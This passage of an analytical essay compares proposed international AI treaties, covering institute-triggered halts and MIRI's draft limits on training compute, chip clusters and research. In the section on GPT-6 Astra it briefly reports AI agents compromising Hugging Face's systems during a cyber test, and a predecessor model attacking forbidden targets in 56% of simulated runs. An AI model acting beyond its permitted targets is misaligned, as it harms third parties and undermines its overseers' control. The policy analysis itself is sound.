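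CAISSI has no such power either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the examples do not include loss of control, which is the reason for the treaty.

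China's position is a bigger gap. Scholefield and colleagues report that China had no official safety institute, only five institutions that together do similar work, although Time counted it among the countries with one. Two of the five, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also develop models. A treaty that needs China would first have to settle who may represent it.

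States without an institute would be bound by judgements they had no part in. The network has one member in Africa and none in Latin America or the Middle East. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Marta Ziosi and others for regional institutes, which would support countries that lack the money or expertise for audits. Southland could turn to such an institute for help, but it would gain a say in decisions about models made elsewhere only if the treaty let regional institutes take part in them. The paper does not address this.

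### Whether a leading state would judge its own case

The paper's summary gives an international network the authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions contain no voting rule and leave enforcement to the member states. Ziosi and others also warn that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, because those tests require deep access and security clearances. They conclude that institutes would have to recognise one another's results.

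An American institute would probably run the decisive tests on an American model, and the American government would carry out any halt. Britain or Japan could object to the conclusion but might not have seen the evidence. The same would be true of a Chinese model. A leading state could in effect decide whether its own models are halted, unless the treaty gave outsiders access to the model and a vote on the result.

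Time argued that safety institutes were suitable judges because they are public bodies, independent of the mostly private laboratories. But they are not independent of their governments. NIST, for example, instructs CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. An official with those instructions would find it awkward to tell a treaty body that development of the leading American model had to stop.

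Recent events have made the problem more obvious. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff at CAISSI, the US center for AI safety, to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so the better-funded judge of risk belongs to a non-leading state.

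CAISSI might not be the American body that decides. Under a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, uses classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. She recommends outside assessment by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers. That might satisfy Congress, but the Chinese government would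 hardly see research centres that work for the Pentagon as neutral.

An institute could also be too severe, at least with foreign models. CAISI assesses the systems of America's adversaries and has evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It didn't need China's permission because Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Any institute can examine the models of Chinese developers who publish their weights, while American companies that keep theirs secret can choose who examines them. But an institute that waits for publication is too late to halt a model, since people will already have copies.

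Governments can choose to test models together, as the British and American institutes did in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. A treaty could require an institute from a second country to take part in every such test. Both leading states would then have to let a foreign government closely examine their most valuable models, which may be why Scholefield and colleagues propose mutual recognition instead.

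### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed them on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

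Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In an assessment directed by experts, it also broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

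Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the auditors would have arrived much earlier. Astra was presumably far above any threshold the institutes would choose, so public evaluators would have tested it during training, with access to its inner workings. Others would have audited OpenAI's security, and could have examined a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. If the institutes had then judged the risk unacceptable, the United States would have had to make OpenAI stop.

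It is hard to say whether the institutes would have ordered a halt, because the treaty does not define "unacceptable". They might have judged the model by itself or together with its safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other systems to catch what the model lets through. These protections would do little good if someone stole the weights and retrained the model to stop refusing.

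Astra's behaviour was more reassuring than its abilities. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Under the Time version, which counts only loss of control, this would have been a decent argument for letting Astra continue. The paper's version also covers malicious use, which would have strengthened the case for a halt. Under either version, the institutes would have needed their own tests, because all these figures come from the developer.

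It is also unclear what a halt would cover. Scholefield and colleagues refer to pausing "development", which includes further training but may not include using or selling a finished model. They do not explain how a pause would end.

OpenAI's finding had no such consequences. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response. Its rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model, not a halt. It decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted at first to a small group of testers. It can also change the rules, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would. A treaty would apply the same standard to every developer, and a finding under it would oblige a government to act.

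The company did voluntarily stop one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delay its largest planned run until 28 August, at what it called great cost. But it alone decided when to resume, and no competitor had to wait. Under the treaty, a rival in China or the United States could also have continued, but only until its own model became as dangerous.

Southland would have had nothing to halt. But its hospitals and banks use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so they would have been exposed to an attack by Astra and would have benefited if the model had found the flaws first. Southland would therefore have had reasons both for and against a halt, but no institute to argue its case.

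### Easier to sign, but possibly too late

Time presents the condition as the treaty's main political advantage. PauseAI wants a global pause on development, but many politicians find that hard to accept while AI does a lot of good and AGI may be a long way off. A conditional treaty would require little of its members at signing. Unlike MIRI's unconditional cap, it would not require the United States to cancel its current projects, and China might like an agreement that would probably stop American companies first.

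The treaty would still be hard to adopt. Even the audits would require a law that the US government currently opposes, since its June 2026 order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they want companies to report incidents so that the public can see the danger growing.

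The objection is that the halt may come too late. Time concedes that AGI might be only a few months of training away after a breakthrough, and argues that the rules should therefore be ready in advance. But rules would not be enough if a model became dangerous between audits. Testing is also risky, as the Hugging Face incident showed, because evaluators have to run a dangerous model to find out what it can do. Twenty-five days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI judged that it could release the model safely. An institute that started work at the warning would have had less than four weeks to reach its own conclusion.

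A halt would also come when it was hardest to obey, because the leading state would then have the most to lose by complying. One of its companies might be months away from the most valuable product ever made, and its government would expect a decisive lead. Both would have far more chips than when the treaty was signed, so the project could restart quickly if the government changed its mind. A cap agreed today would have to overcome that resistance only once, before the largest projects exist.

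The institutes could meet part of this objection by setting the threshold well below the point of danger, which Time's phrase "too close to loss of control" allows. They would then be halting models that had not yet done anything alarming, based on tests that their own scientists consider immature. Members could agree on the tests and the pass marks before signing, when no one's model was at risk of being halted. That would make the treaty harder to evade later, but the American and Chinese governments would also see roughly when their companies would have to stop, and the treaty might then be no easier to sign than a cap.

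## MIRI's draft agreement: training caps, chip consolidation and research bans

MIRI's draft would ban large training runs from the start, without waiting for a particular model to be found dangerous. Scher and colleagues reject a later pause because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. They also argue that a later pause would be harder to verify. Once a model capable of causing a catastrophe existed, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as new training, which would require more intrusive checks.

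Article I forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence or to let anyone on its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that directly, so the draft relies on limits they can measure. Unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

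Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study, but the numbers have not changed so far. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the three training limits and the limit on chip clusters. Scher and colleagues describe the same framework in the abstract of the conference proceedings version, published that July.

### Three limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
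| A new model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Further training, or post-training, adapts a finished model, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Article II counts all training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, so a company could not continue such a model's original training up to 10^24 FLOP. The definitions leave unclear whether the compute from several runs on one model is added together. If it isn't, a company could do ten runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each and use nearly 10^24 in total, though inspectors could refuse to approve them.

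A developer that wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must submit all its training code and data, with an estimate of the total compute. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before it starts. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP, for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

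The draft also closes the 2023 compute cap treaty's loophole for calculations that use less precise numbers. A company counts its total operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to allow for improvements in algorithms. They cite research by Anson Ho and others, who found that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Each year of delay before signing would therefore allow more capable models under the same cap, and give the leading companies another year to build models they could keep.

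### Models above the cap stay in use

By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. About 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's summary. The draft does not require anyone to delete these models or stop using them, so companies could keep selling access to them and anyone who had downloaded one could keep it.

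Scher and colleagues explain that governments cannot realistically stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but can stop large modifications to them. Governments could order companies to withdraw models kept on the companies' own servers, but the draft is lenient toward these models in order to preserve the AI services people already use.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below the current maximum. That treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's draft is much more lenient about the leading states' existing models, because it forbids only new models above the cap and allows the old ones to stay in use.

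Northland could therefore keep selling its 10^26 model but could use no more than a thousandth of the original compute in any later training run on it. Southland could not train a model to match it but could download any published model, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The gap between the two countries would depend on how much better Northland's secret models were than the best public ones on the day the agreement took effect.

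### Sixteen chips, a week and two years

Training limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires governments to bring every covered chip cluster into a monitored facility. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they share a site, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job. The memory limit, which MIRI's summary leaves out, is meant to stop people from secretly spreading a training run across many small clusters.

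Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but the summary compares the amount to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Two standard eight-H100 servers would stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it.

Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At 8 bits an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so the calculation runs as follows:

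16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Appendix D repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and gives a target date for registering clusters of each size. The times below for 10^23 FLOP follow from the same assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | To 10^22 FLOP | To 10^23 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
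| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the approval level in a week but would need two years to break the ban on new models. The same chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in only 73 days, so a small group could secretly retrain a published model on hardware it never had to declare.

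Scher and colleagues say negotiators might have to lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents. A lower limit would catch more cheating but would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably one with 10,000 too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

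### Declaring and moving the chips

Article V gives each party 120 days to find all its covered clusters and move them to declared facilities. By the same deadline, the party must submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Any later transfer, even within the country, needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, so an owner could not declare a chip broken and then secretly repair it.

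Appendix D allows up to two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, so a government that followed its timetable would break the deadline in Article V. MIRI's summary gives no deadline. The conflict between the article and the appendix matters most to countries whose chips are scattered among universities and small companies. It has less effect on safety, because most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities that governments would register in the first days. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, would be due on the first day.

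Moving the chips would disrupt small owners more than large ones. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place and in private hands once it had monitoring equipment and better security. A cluster of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a larger facility, where its owner could use it remotely. Southland's university would therefore have to send away its hundred chips, while Northland's largest companies would keep theirs on site.

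Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips in other people's buildings. But a country with no large data centre would have to build a secure facility or, with approval, send its chips abroad. If it sent them abroad, its researchers would depend on a foreign host to maintain their remote access.

Chip owners would receive compensation from their own governments, which might buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs early. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A poorer government might have fewer chips to buy but also less money to spend on them.

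### Switching chips off without destroying them

Inspectors would need to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. The technical body could therefore order slower connections, or limit the chips' speed. If it still could not verify what a set of chips was doing, Article VII would require the owner to switch them off until it could.

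Many chip owners might face permanent on-site monitoring or a shutdown in the first years. Scher and colleagues say current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security flaws, so governments would have to choose one or the other. They think it would take two to five years to develop controls inside new chips that could withstand tampering by a state. They are more optimistic about adding controls to old chips, which might take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

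Inference could become a problem too. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training rather than inference. They warned that if companies kept improving their models before an agreement, verification would become harder and more expensive, or perhaps impossible. A government that signed later might then have to switch off chips it could have kept running under an earlier agreement.

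The draft does not require general destruction of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destruction would make the world safer in one respect. A state that broke the agreement while it had working chips might build a dangerous system quickly. Without chips or chip factories, it might first need a decade or more to build them, which would give others far more time to intervene. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they are not convinced that the extra time justifies giving up all the useful work chips do. They also present the choice as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

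The draft's biggest concession to the United States is that it requires countries to consolidate their AI chips rather than destroy them. The United States has about 72% of the computing power, so it would bear most of the burden of an order to destroy chips everywhere.

### Control of chip factories and sales

Governments would soon lose track of existing chips if factories kept adding new ones without records. Article VI puts monitors at each stage of production, from making memory and the main processor to final assembly. A factory that the monitors could not cover would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

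The rules for sales depend on the product and the buyer.

| Product | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Needs authorisation, normally granted | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Needs authorisation, with no presumption of approval | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

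Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines than about AI chips because the chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. They especially worry that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry with the other parties' help and then withdraw.

The last row covers far more than AI, because Article II defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The industry has made such chips since about 2011, and they are in cars, phones and ordinary computers. A state outside the agreement might therefore need a foreign authority's permission to import parts for its car factories.

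The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. Any such limit should allow owners to replace ageing chips, with modest expansion for approved uses. Replacing old chips one for one would preserve each country's present share. If Northland had 72 chips and Southland had one, replacement alone would leave that gap unchanged. The council could narrow the gap by giving more of the expansion to countries with few chips, but Article VI contains no rule for dividing it.

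### Research that would have to stop

Article VIII restricts research in four areas:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities
- better ways to make AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they opened it to review. Governments would have to stop prohibited work, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

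Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the chip limits, eventually making even home computers dangerous. ControlAI's licensing thresholds have the same problem. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. The rules on chips have a similar purpose, because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

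The first of the four restrictions would fall mainly on people who work for American companies. Scher and colleagues count 2,708 contributors credited on six leading models. Of these, 2,164 worked on GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all from American companies, and 544 worked on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The ratio is roughly four to one, but companies credit people differently. Allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies worldwide.

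How much a research ban burdens a country also depends on what that country could have done with the discoveries. A laboratory with few chips would gain more from a method that halves the compute it needs than from the right to run a training job it cannot afford. A ban on such methods therefore blocks the cheapest way Southland might have caught up.

### Leaving the agreement

A state may withdraw on much the same grounds as under the compute cap treaty, but must give 12 months' notice instead of six. During that time, Article XV requires it to transfer all its covered clusters and other assets that could help build superintelligence, such as machines for making advanced chips, to a council-approved custodian abroad or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the precedents they readily found.

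Withdrawal is the one case in which a law-abiding state might have to destroy its hardware, and the losses would be very unequal. Southland would lose a few small clusters, while the United States would lose most of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan would lose more than its AI business, because the draft's definition of advanced chips covers so much of what its factories make.

A large state that withdrew might well refuse to ship its data centres abroad. An American president who had decided that the country's supreme interests required it to leave would seem to have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger methods, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's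 clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The parties could also put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. This would give the host countries a power over the leading states that most of the draft does not give them.

MIRI's summary mentions the notice period and steps to prevent a departing state from pursuing superintelligence, but omits the requirement that the state remove or disable its hardware.

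### What the United States cedes and keeps

Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is true of future models. American companies could not train a successor to any of their best models. Nvidia could not design a better AI chip unless the technical body classified the work as controlled and allowed it. OpenAI, Google and other leading American developers would have to give up the research that has kept them ahead, and much of their value to investors depends on products they could no longer build. The same cap would apply to the American armed forces.

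But the United States would keep most of the gains it has already made from its lead in AI. Its companies could go on selling their best models, and no foreign laboratory could legally train a new model to match them. With most of the world's AI chips, the companies could also get better answers from the same models by running them longer on each question.

The US lead in models is also shorter than its lead in chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under the agreement, American companies would keep this lead for as long as the ban lasted, which could be decades, whereas without it the United States would have to keep spending to stay ahead.

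Whether an American government would accept these terms depends on why it wants to lead in AI. If it wants income and influence from today's AI, the terms are fairly generous. If it expects the first country with much more powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage, it would be giving up that advantage while it was the country most likely to gain it. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody can gain this advantage because nobody could control the resulting system, but a government would have to believe this before it signed.

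### China's terms

China would also have to end its frontier training, but it would benefit because American companies would have to stop at the same time. If its share of the world's computing power were frozen at about 10%, China might be better off in the short term than in a race in which that share kept shrinking.

In the long term, the agreement is harder on China because it would make an independent chip industry difficult to build. Chinese factories could continue to make their present AI chips under monitoring, but they would need authorisation, which the United States could veto, to buy foreign machines for making better ones. The research ban might also stop China from developing its own machines and processes, depending on what counts as an "advancement" in chip-making. Chinese engineers could still copy what Taiwan already does if the word means progress beyond the best factories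 in the world, but not if it means progress beyond a factory's own present methods. Article VIII does not settle this, and it may be the most important question in the text for China.

The presumption in favour of chip sales between parties could help China. Most of the chips it lacks come from companies that the United States bars from selling to it, and an agreement to monitor all large clusters would weaken the American case for those controls. But the presumption only governs how the technical body treats a proposed sale. It does not oblige the United States to lift its controls or any company to sell. If the controls stayed, China would have to replace its ageing chips with domestic ones that it might not be allowed to improve.

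The ban on research into more efficient training would take another advantage from China, whose companies are good at working with little compute. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would force everyone to economise, and Chinese researchers might do well under it if they could keep improving their methods. The research ban would prevent them from competing in this way.

Chips smuggled into China could also make its declaration embarrassing. The register would include serial numbers, which American officials could use to trace the sellers, and Article V contains no amnesty for owners who come forward. Some owners would presumably hide their chips, and China might then appear to be cheating when its government had been unable to find them.

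### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

A few companies outside the two leading states make products that almost every AI chip requires. This makes the draft practical to enforce, but it would also burden those companies' countries, whether or not they develop AI models themselves.

Probably only two or three factories in the world can run the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for most AI chips, so monitors in those factories could count nearly all of the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC could keep selling to parties to the agreement, but a production limit could end its growth in AI chips, and the research ban might stop it from introducing a better process for them. The same processes make smartphone chips, so monitors would have to decide whether an improvement for phones was really an improvement for AI.

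Taiwan's legal position makes this more delicate. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI. But China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be a founding member of the Executive Council and would therefore share control over production limits for Taiwan's most important industry. A Taiwanese government might find that harder to accept than the inspections.

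The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Each sale of a machine, even to another party to the agreement, would need authorisation, and the presumption that helps chip sellers does not apply. A limit on the number of chips would also reduce demand for the machines, and the research ban could prevent ASML from selling a better model. ASML would lose the income from new factories that chipmakers cancelled, though its losses would probably come later than those of AI companies.

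South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Monitoring of a chip would begin with this memory, and the ban on better chip components could freeze its development. Samsung also makes processors, phones and ordinary memory, which would stay legal. South Korea could fall back on these products, but inspectors might also want to check the factories that make them, to confirm that they make nothing else.

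These countries would at least keep their existing business. Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips, which would be simpler to enforce, but rejected the idea as long as monitoring works, because the chips can still do a great deal of good. Their production article includes no payment to suppliers for lost sales. Suppliers that refused to sign would do worse, since parties could not buy machines for them or sell them AI chips, and the coalition aims to leave no unmonitored factory in business.

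### The remaining states

The draft's lowest limit, which requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, matters most for Southland. Its best laboratory has never used more than that. The laboratory could repeat its past work freely, but for any larger run it would have to show its code and data to foreign inspectors and get permission from the United States and China. The ban at 10^24 FLOP would matter only much later, if at all.

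Southland would have more freedom to adapt existing models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Adapting a published model of 70 billion parameters with a billion tokens, enough text for thousands of books, would therefore take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4% of the amount that requires approval. A hospital or start-up could do this on a cluster too small to declare, so most practical uses of AI in Southland could continue as before.

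A middle-sized AI power such as France would lose the chance to catch up with the American leaders. Mistral could keep its existing models but could not train a new one large enough to compete, and its researchers could not look for methods that need less compute. France has invested enough to lose something substantial but too little to gain much from a freeze. The Gulf states could keep the large data centres they host for American companies, but would have to register them and accept the same restrictions on their use.

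States that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to new AI chips and the machines for making them. Their companies could still rent chips in member countries, where monitors could check that they weren't used for banned training. Scher and colleagues say the parties could also cut off these rentals, and even access to finished models. Article I gives only parties the right to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips, so a non-member would have no recognised claim even to the chips already on its territory.

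## MIRI's draft agreement: inspections, vetoes and enforcement

The training limits in MIRI's draft apply to every party, but the United States and China would decide how to enforce them and when to change them. The two countries make up the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and most of its decisions need the consent of both. Each can therefore block most decisions the other wants, but non-leading states have no vote.

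### A council of two

Scher and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training plans and proposes detailed rules, under a Director-General who serves a four-year term and may serve a second. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. Article III requires consensus for all the council's "proactive" decisions, so any one member can block them. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

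In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone, for example by lowering a training limit or widening the research ban. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Southland might have to cancel overnight a training run that had been lawful, and only the American and Chinese governments would decide whether the change became permanent.

The council may invite selected states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Article III sets no test for earning a permanent seat. Adding a seat would presumably change the governance structure, which requires an amendment and therefore the agreement of both existing members. Scher and colleagues expect states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, to gain seats through negotiation. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have such leverage, and would be wise to use it before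 they sign. But MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the council as the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

Under Article XIV, the council can also amend the agreement. It sends each proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but only its own members need to agree for the amendment to take effect. Other states may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Every three years it must invite all parties to a review conference, which has no power to change the text. The commentary on Article XIV still describes revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties". That sentence also appears in the commentary on an earlier version, which gave every party a veto, but it does not match the current amendment rule.

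Southland could therefore sign one agreement and later be bound by another. It could withdraw only by giving up its covered chip clusters, so a government that joins is in effect accepting whatever the United States and China may later agree on.

The arrangement favours the non-leading states in one respect, because only council members pay for the coalition's regular budget, in shares they set themselves. Southland would still have to pay for its own enforcement agency and for moving its chips, but not for the inspectors. Since the budget also needs consensus, either leading state could hold it up.

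### A Southland laboratory asks for approval

Suppose Southland's laboratory wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times as much as it has ever used. The job would take about six days on 100 H100-equivalents at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

The technical body's staff would first review the laboratory's plan. They may examine the data at the training site or through a secure connection, and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. They also agree in advance on small changes the laboratory may make during the run.

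An American and a Chinese inspector must then come to the site and consent in writing. Article IV lets either of them withhold approval or demand changes, with no deadline and no limit on the grounds for refusal. A six-day job could wait for months because Southland had quarrelled with China over fishing rights, or because the United States wanted to protect an American company with a similar product.

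If the American inspector refused, Southland could raise a dispute under Article XI. The United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. After that, Southland could turn only to the Executive Council, where the United States could presumably block any decision against it.

The technical body could make this easier by giving safe uses, such as medical technology, a presumption of approval. Any council member could veto that concession, and it is unclear whether the laboratory would still need the two signatures.

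American and Chinese companies need the same signatures for runs of this size. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American run, but the United States could respond to an unfair refusal by blocking a Chinese run. Southland sends no inspectors to American or Chinese sites, so it could not respond in the same way.

Once training starts, the technical body may ask for saved copies of the model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Article XIII provides that no government will gain access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the technical body to pass all the compliance information it receives to the United States and China. The draft does not specify whether a saved copy counts as information, and Southland's laboratory would want this clarified before handing over a copy.

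### Everyday monitoring of chips and researchers

Parties accept continuous monitoring of declared sites under Article VII. Inspectors might work in the building, watch through tamper-proof cameras, or measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare each computing job, then rerun some to check the declarations.

Large-scale inspection has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and that the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Data centres are harder to inspect without seeing the owner's secrets, because inspectors have to learn what the chips are calculating, while a nuclear seal only has to show that nobody has moved the material.

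Most of this monitoring would take place in the United States because most of the chips are there. Article VII mentions controls that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use. If these decisions also require consensus, the United States could block the council from switching off American chips, while Southland would have no say over its own.

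Inspectors would also monitor people. Article IX suggests enforcing the research ban by having American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. A researcher's own government might supervise the interview. The coalition could also track where these researchers work and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. Most of the people affected would probably work for American companies. However, an American researcher would face questioning by one foreign government and a French researcher by two, while France would have no right to question American or Chinese researchers.

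The United States and China would also have far more information than the other parties. Both would run their own verification programmes, using satellites and spies as well as the coalition's records. Article X forbids the technical body to filter or withhold anything relevant from them, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Other parties have no such right. In a dispute, the council gives them the information it considers appropriate.

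Scher and colleagues think that neither leading state would trust the other without its own analysis, which seems right. As a result, the governments of Southland's strongest competitors learn where its chips are and what its laboratories are training. The draft includes precautions against leaks, but they don't keep this information from those two governments, which are entitled to receive it.

Every party must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The most useful informants would probably come from American and Chinese companies or military projects. Southland might have to shelter a Chinese engineer against Beijing's wishes while waiting for Beijing's approval for its own next training run.

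### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Article VII allows different checks for different facilities. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. The commentary gives intelligence agencies and armed forces as examples, because they may own large clusters for work unrelated to AI.

Countries with many large military and intelligence data centres, such as the United States and China, would use this rule most. Southland might have one defence ministry cluster that qualifies. But the rule would disadvantage the leading states in one way, because Scher and colleagues expect data centres that once trained frontier models to need closer monitoring than others.

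Scher and colleagues concede that unequal checks might make the agreement less viable if states see them as unfair. The earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, makes the same concession but adds "especially if the decision making around these processes is unbalanced". Scher and colleagues' version omits that clause, perhaps for length, though the warning fits their draft better than the earlier one because theirs gives two states control of those decisions.

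Even if everyone accepts the principle, lighter access to military data centres weakens the agreement where the leading states are most likely to suspect each other, because these sites are good places to hide a forbidden training run. Negotiators would have to find automated checks that both armed forces trusted, and Scher and colleagues say verification research is still at an early stage.

### A challenge inspection in a third country

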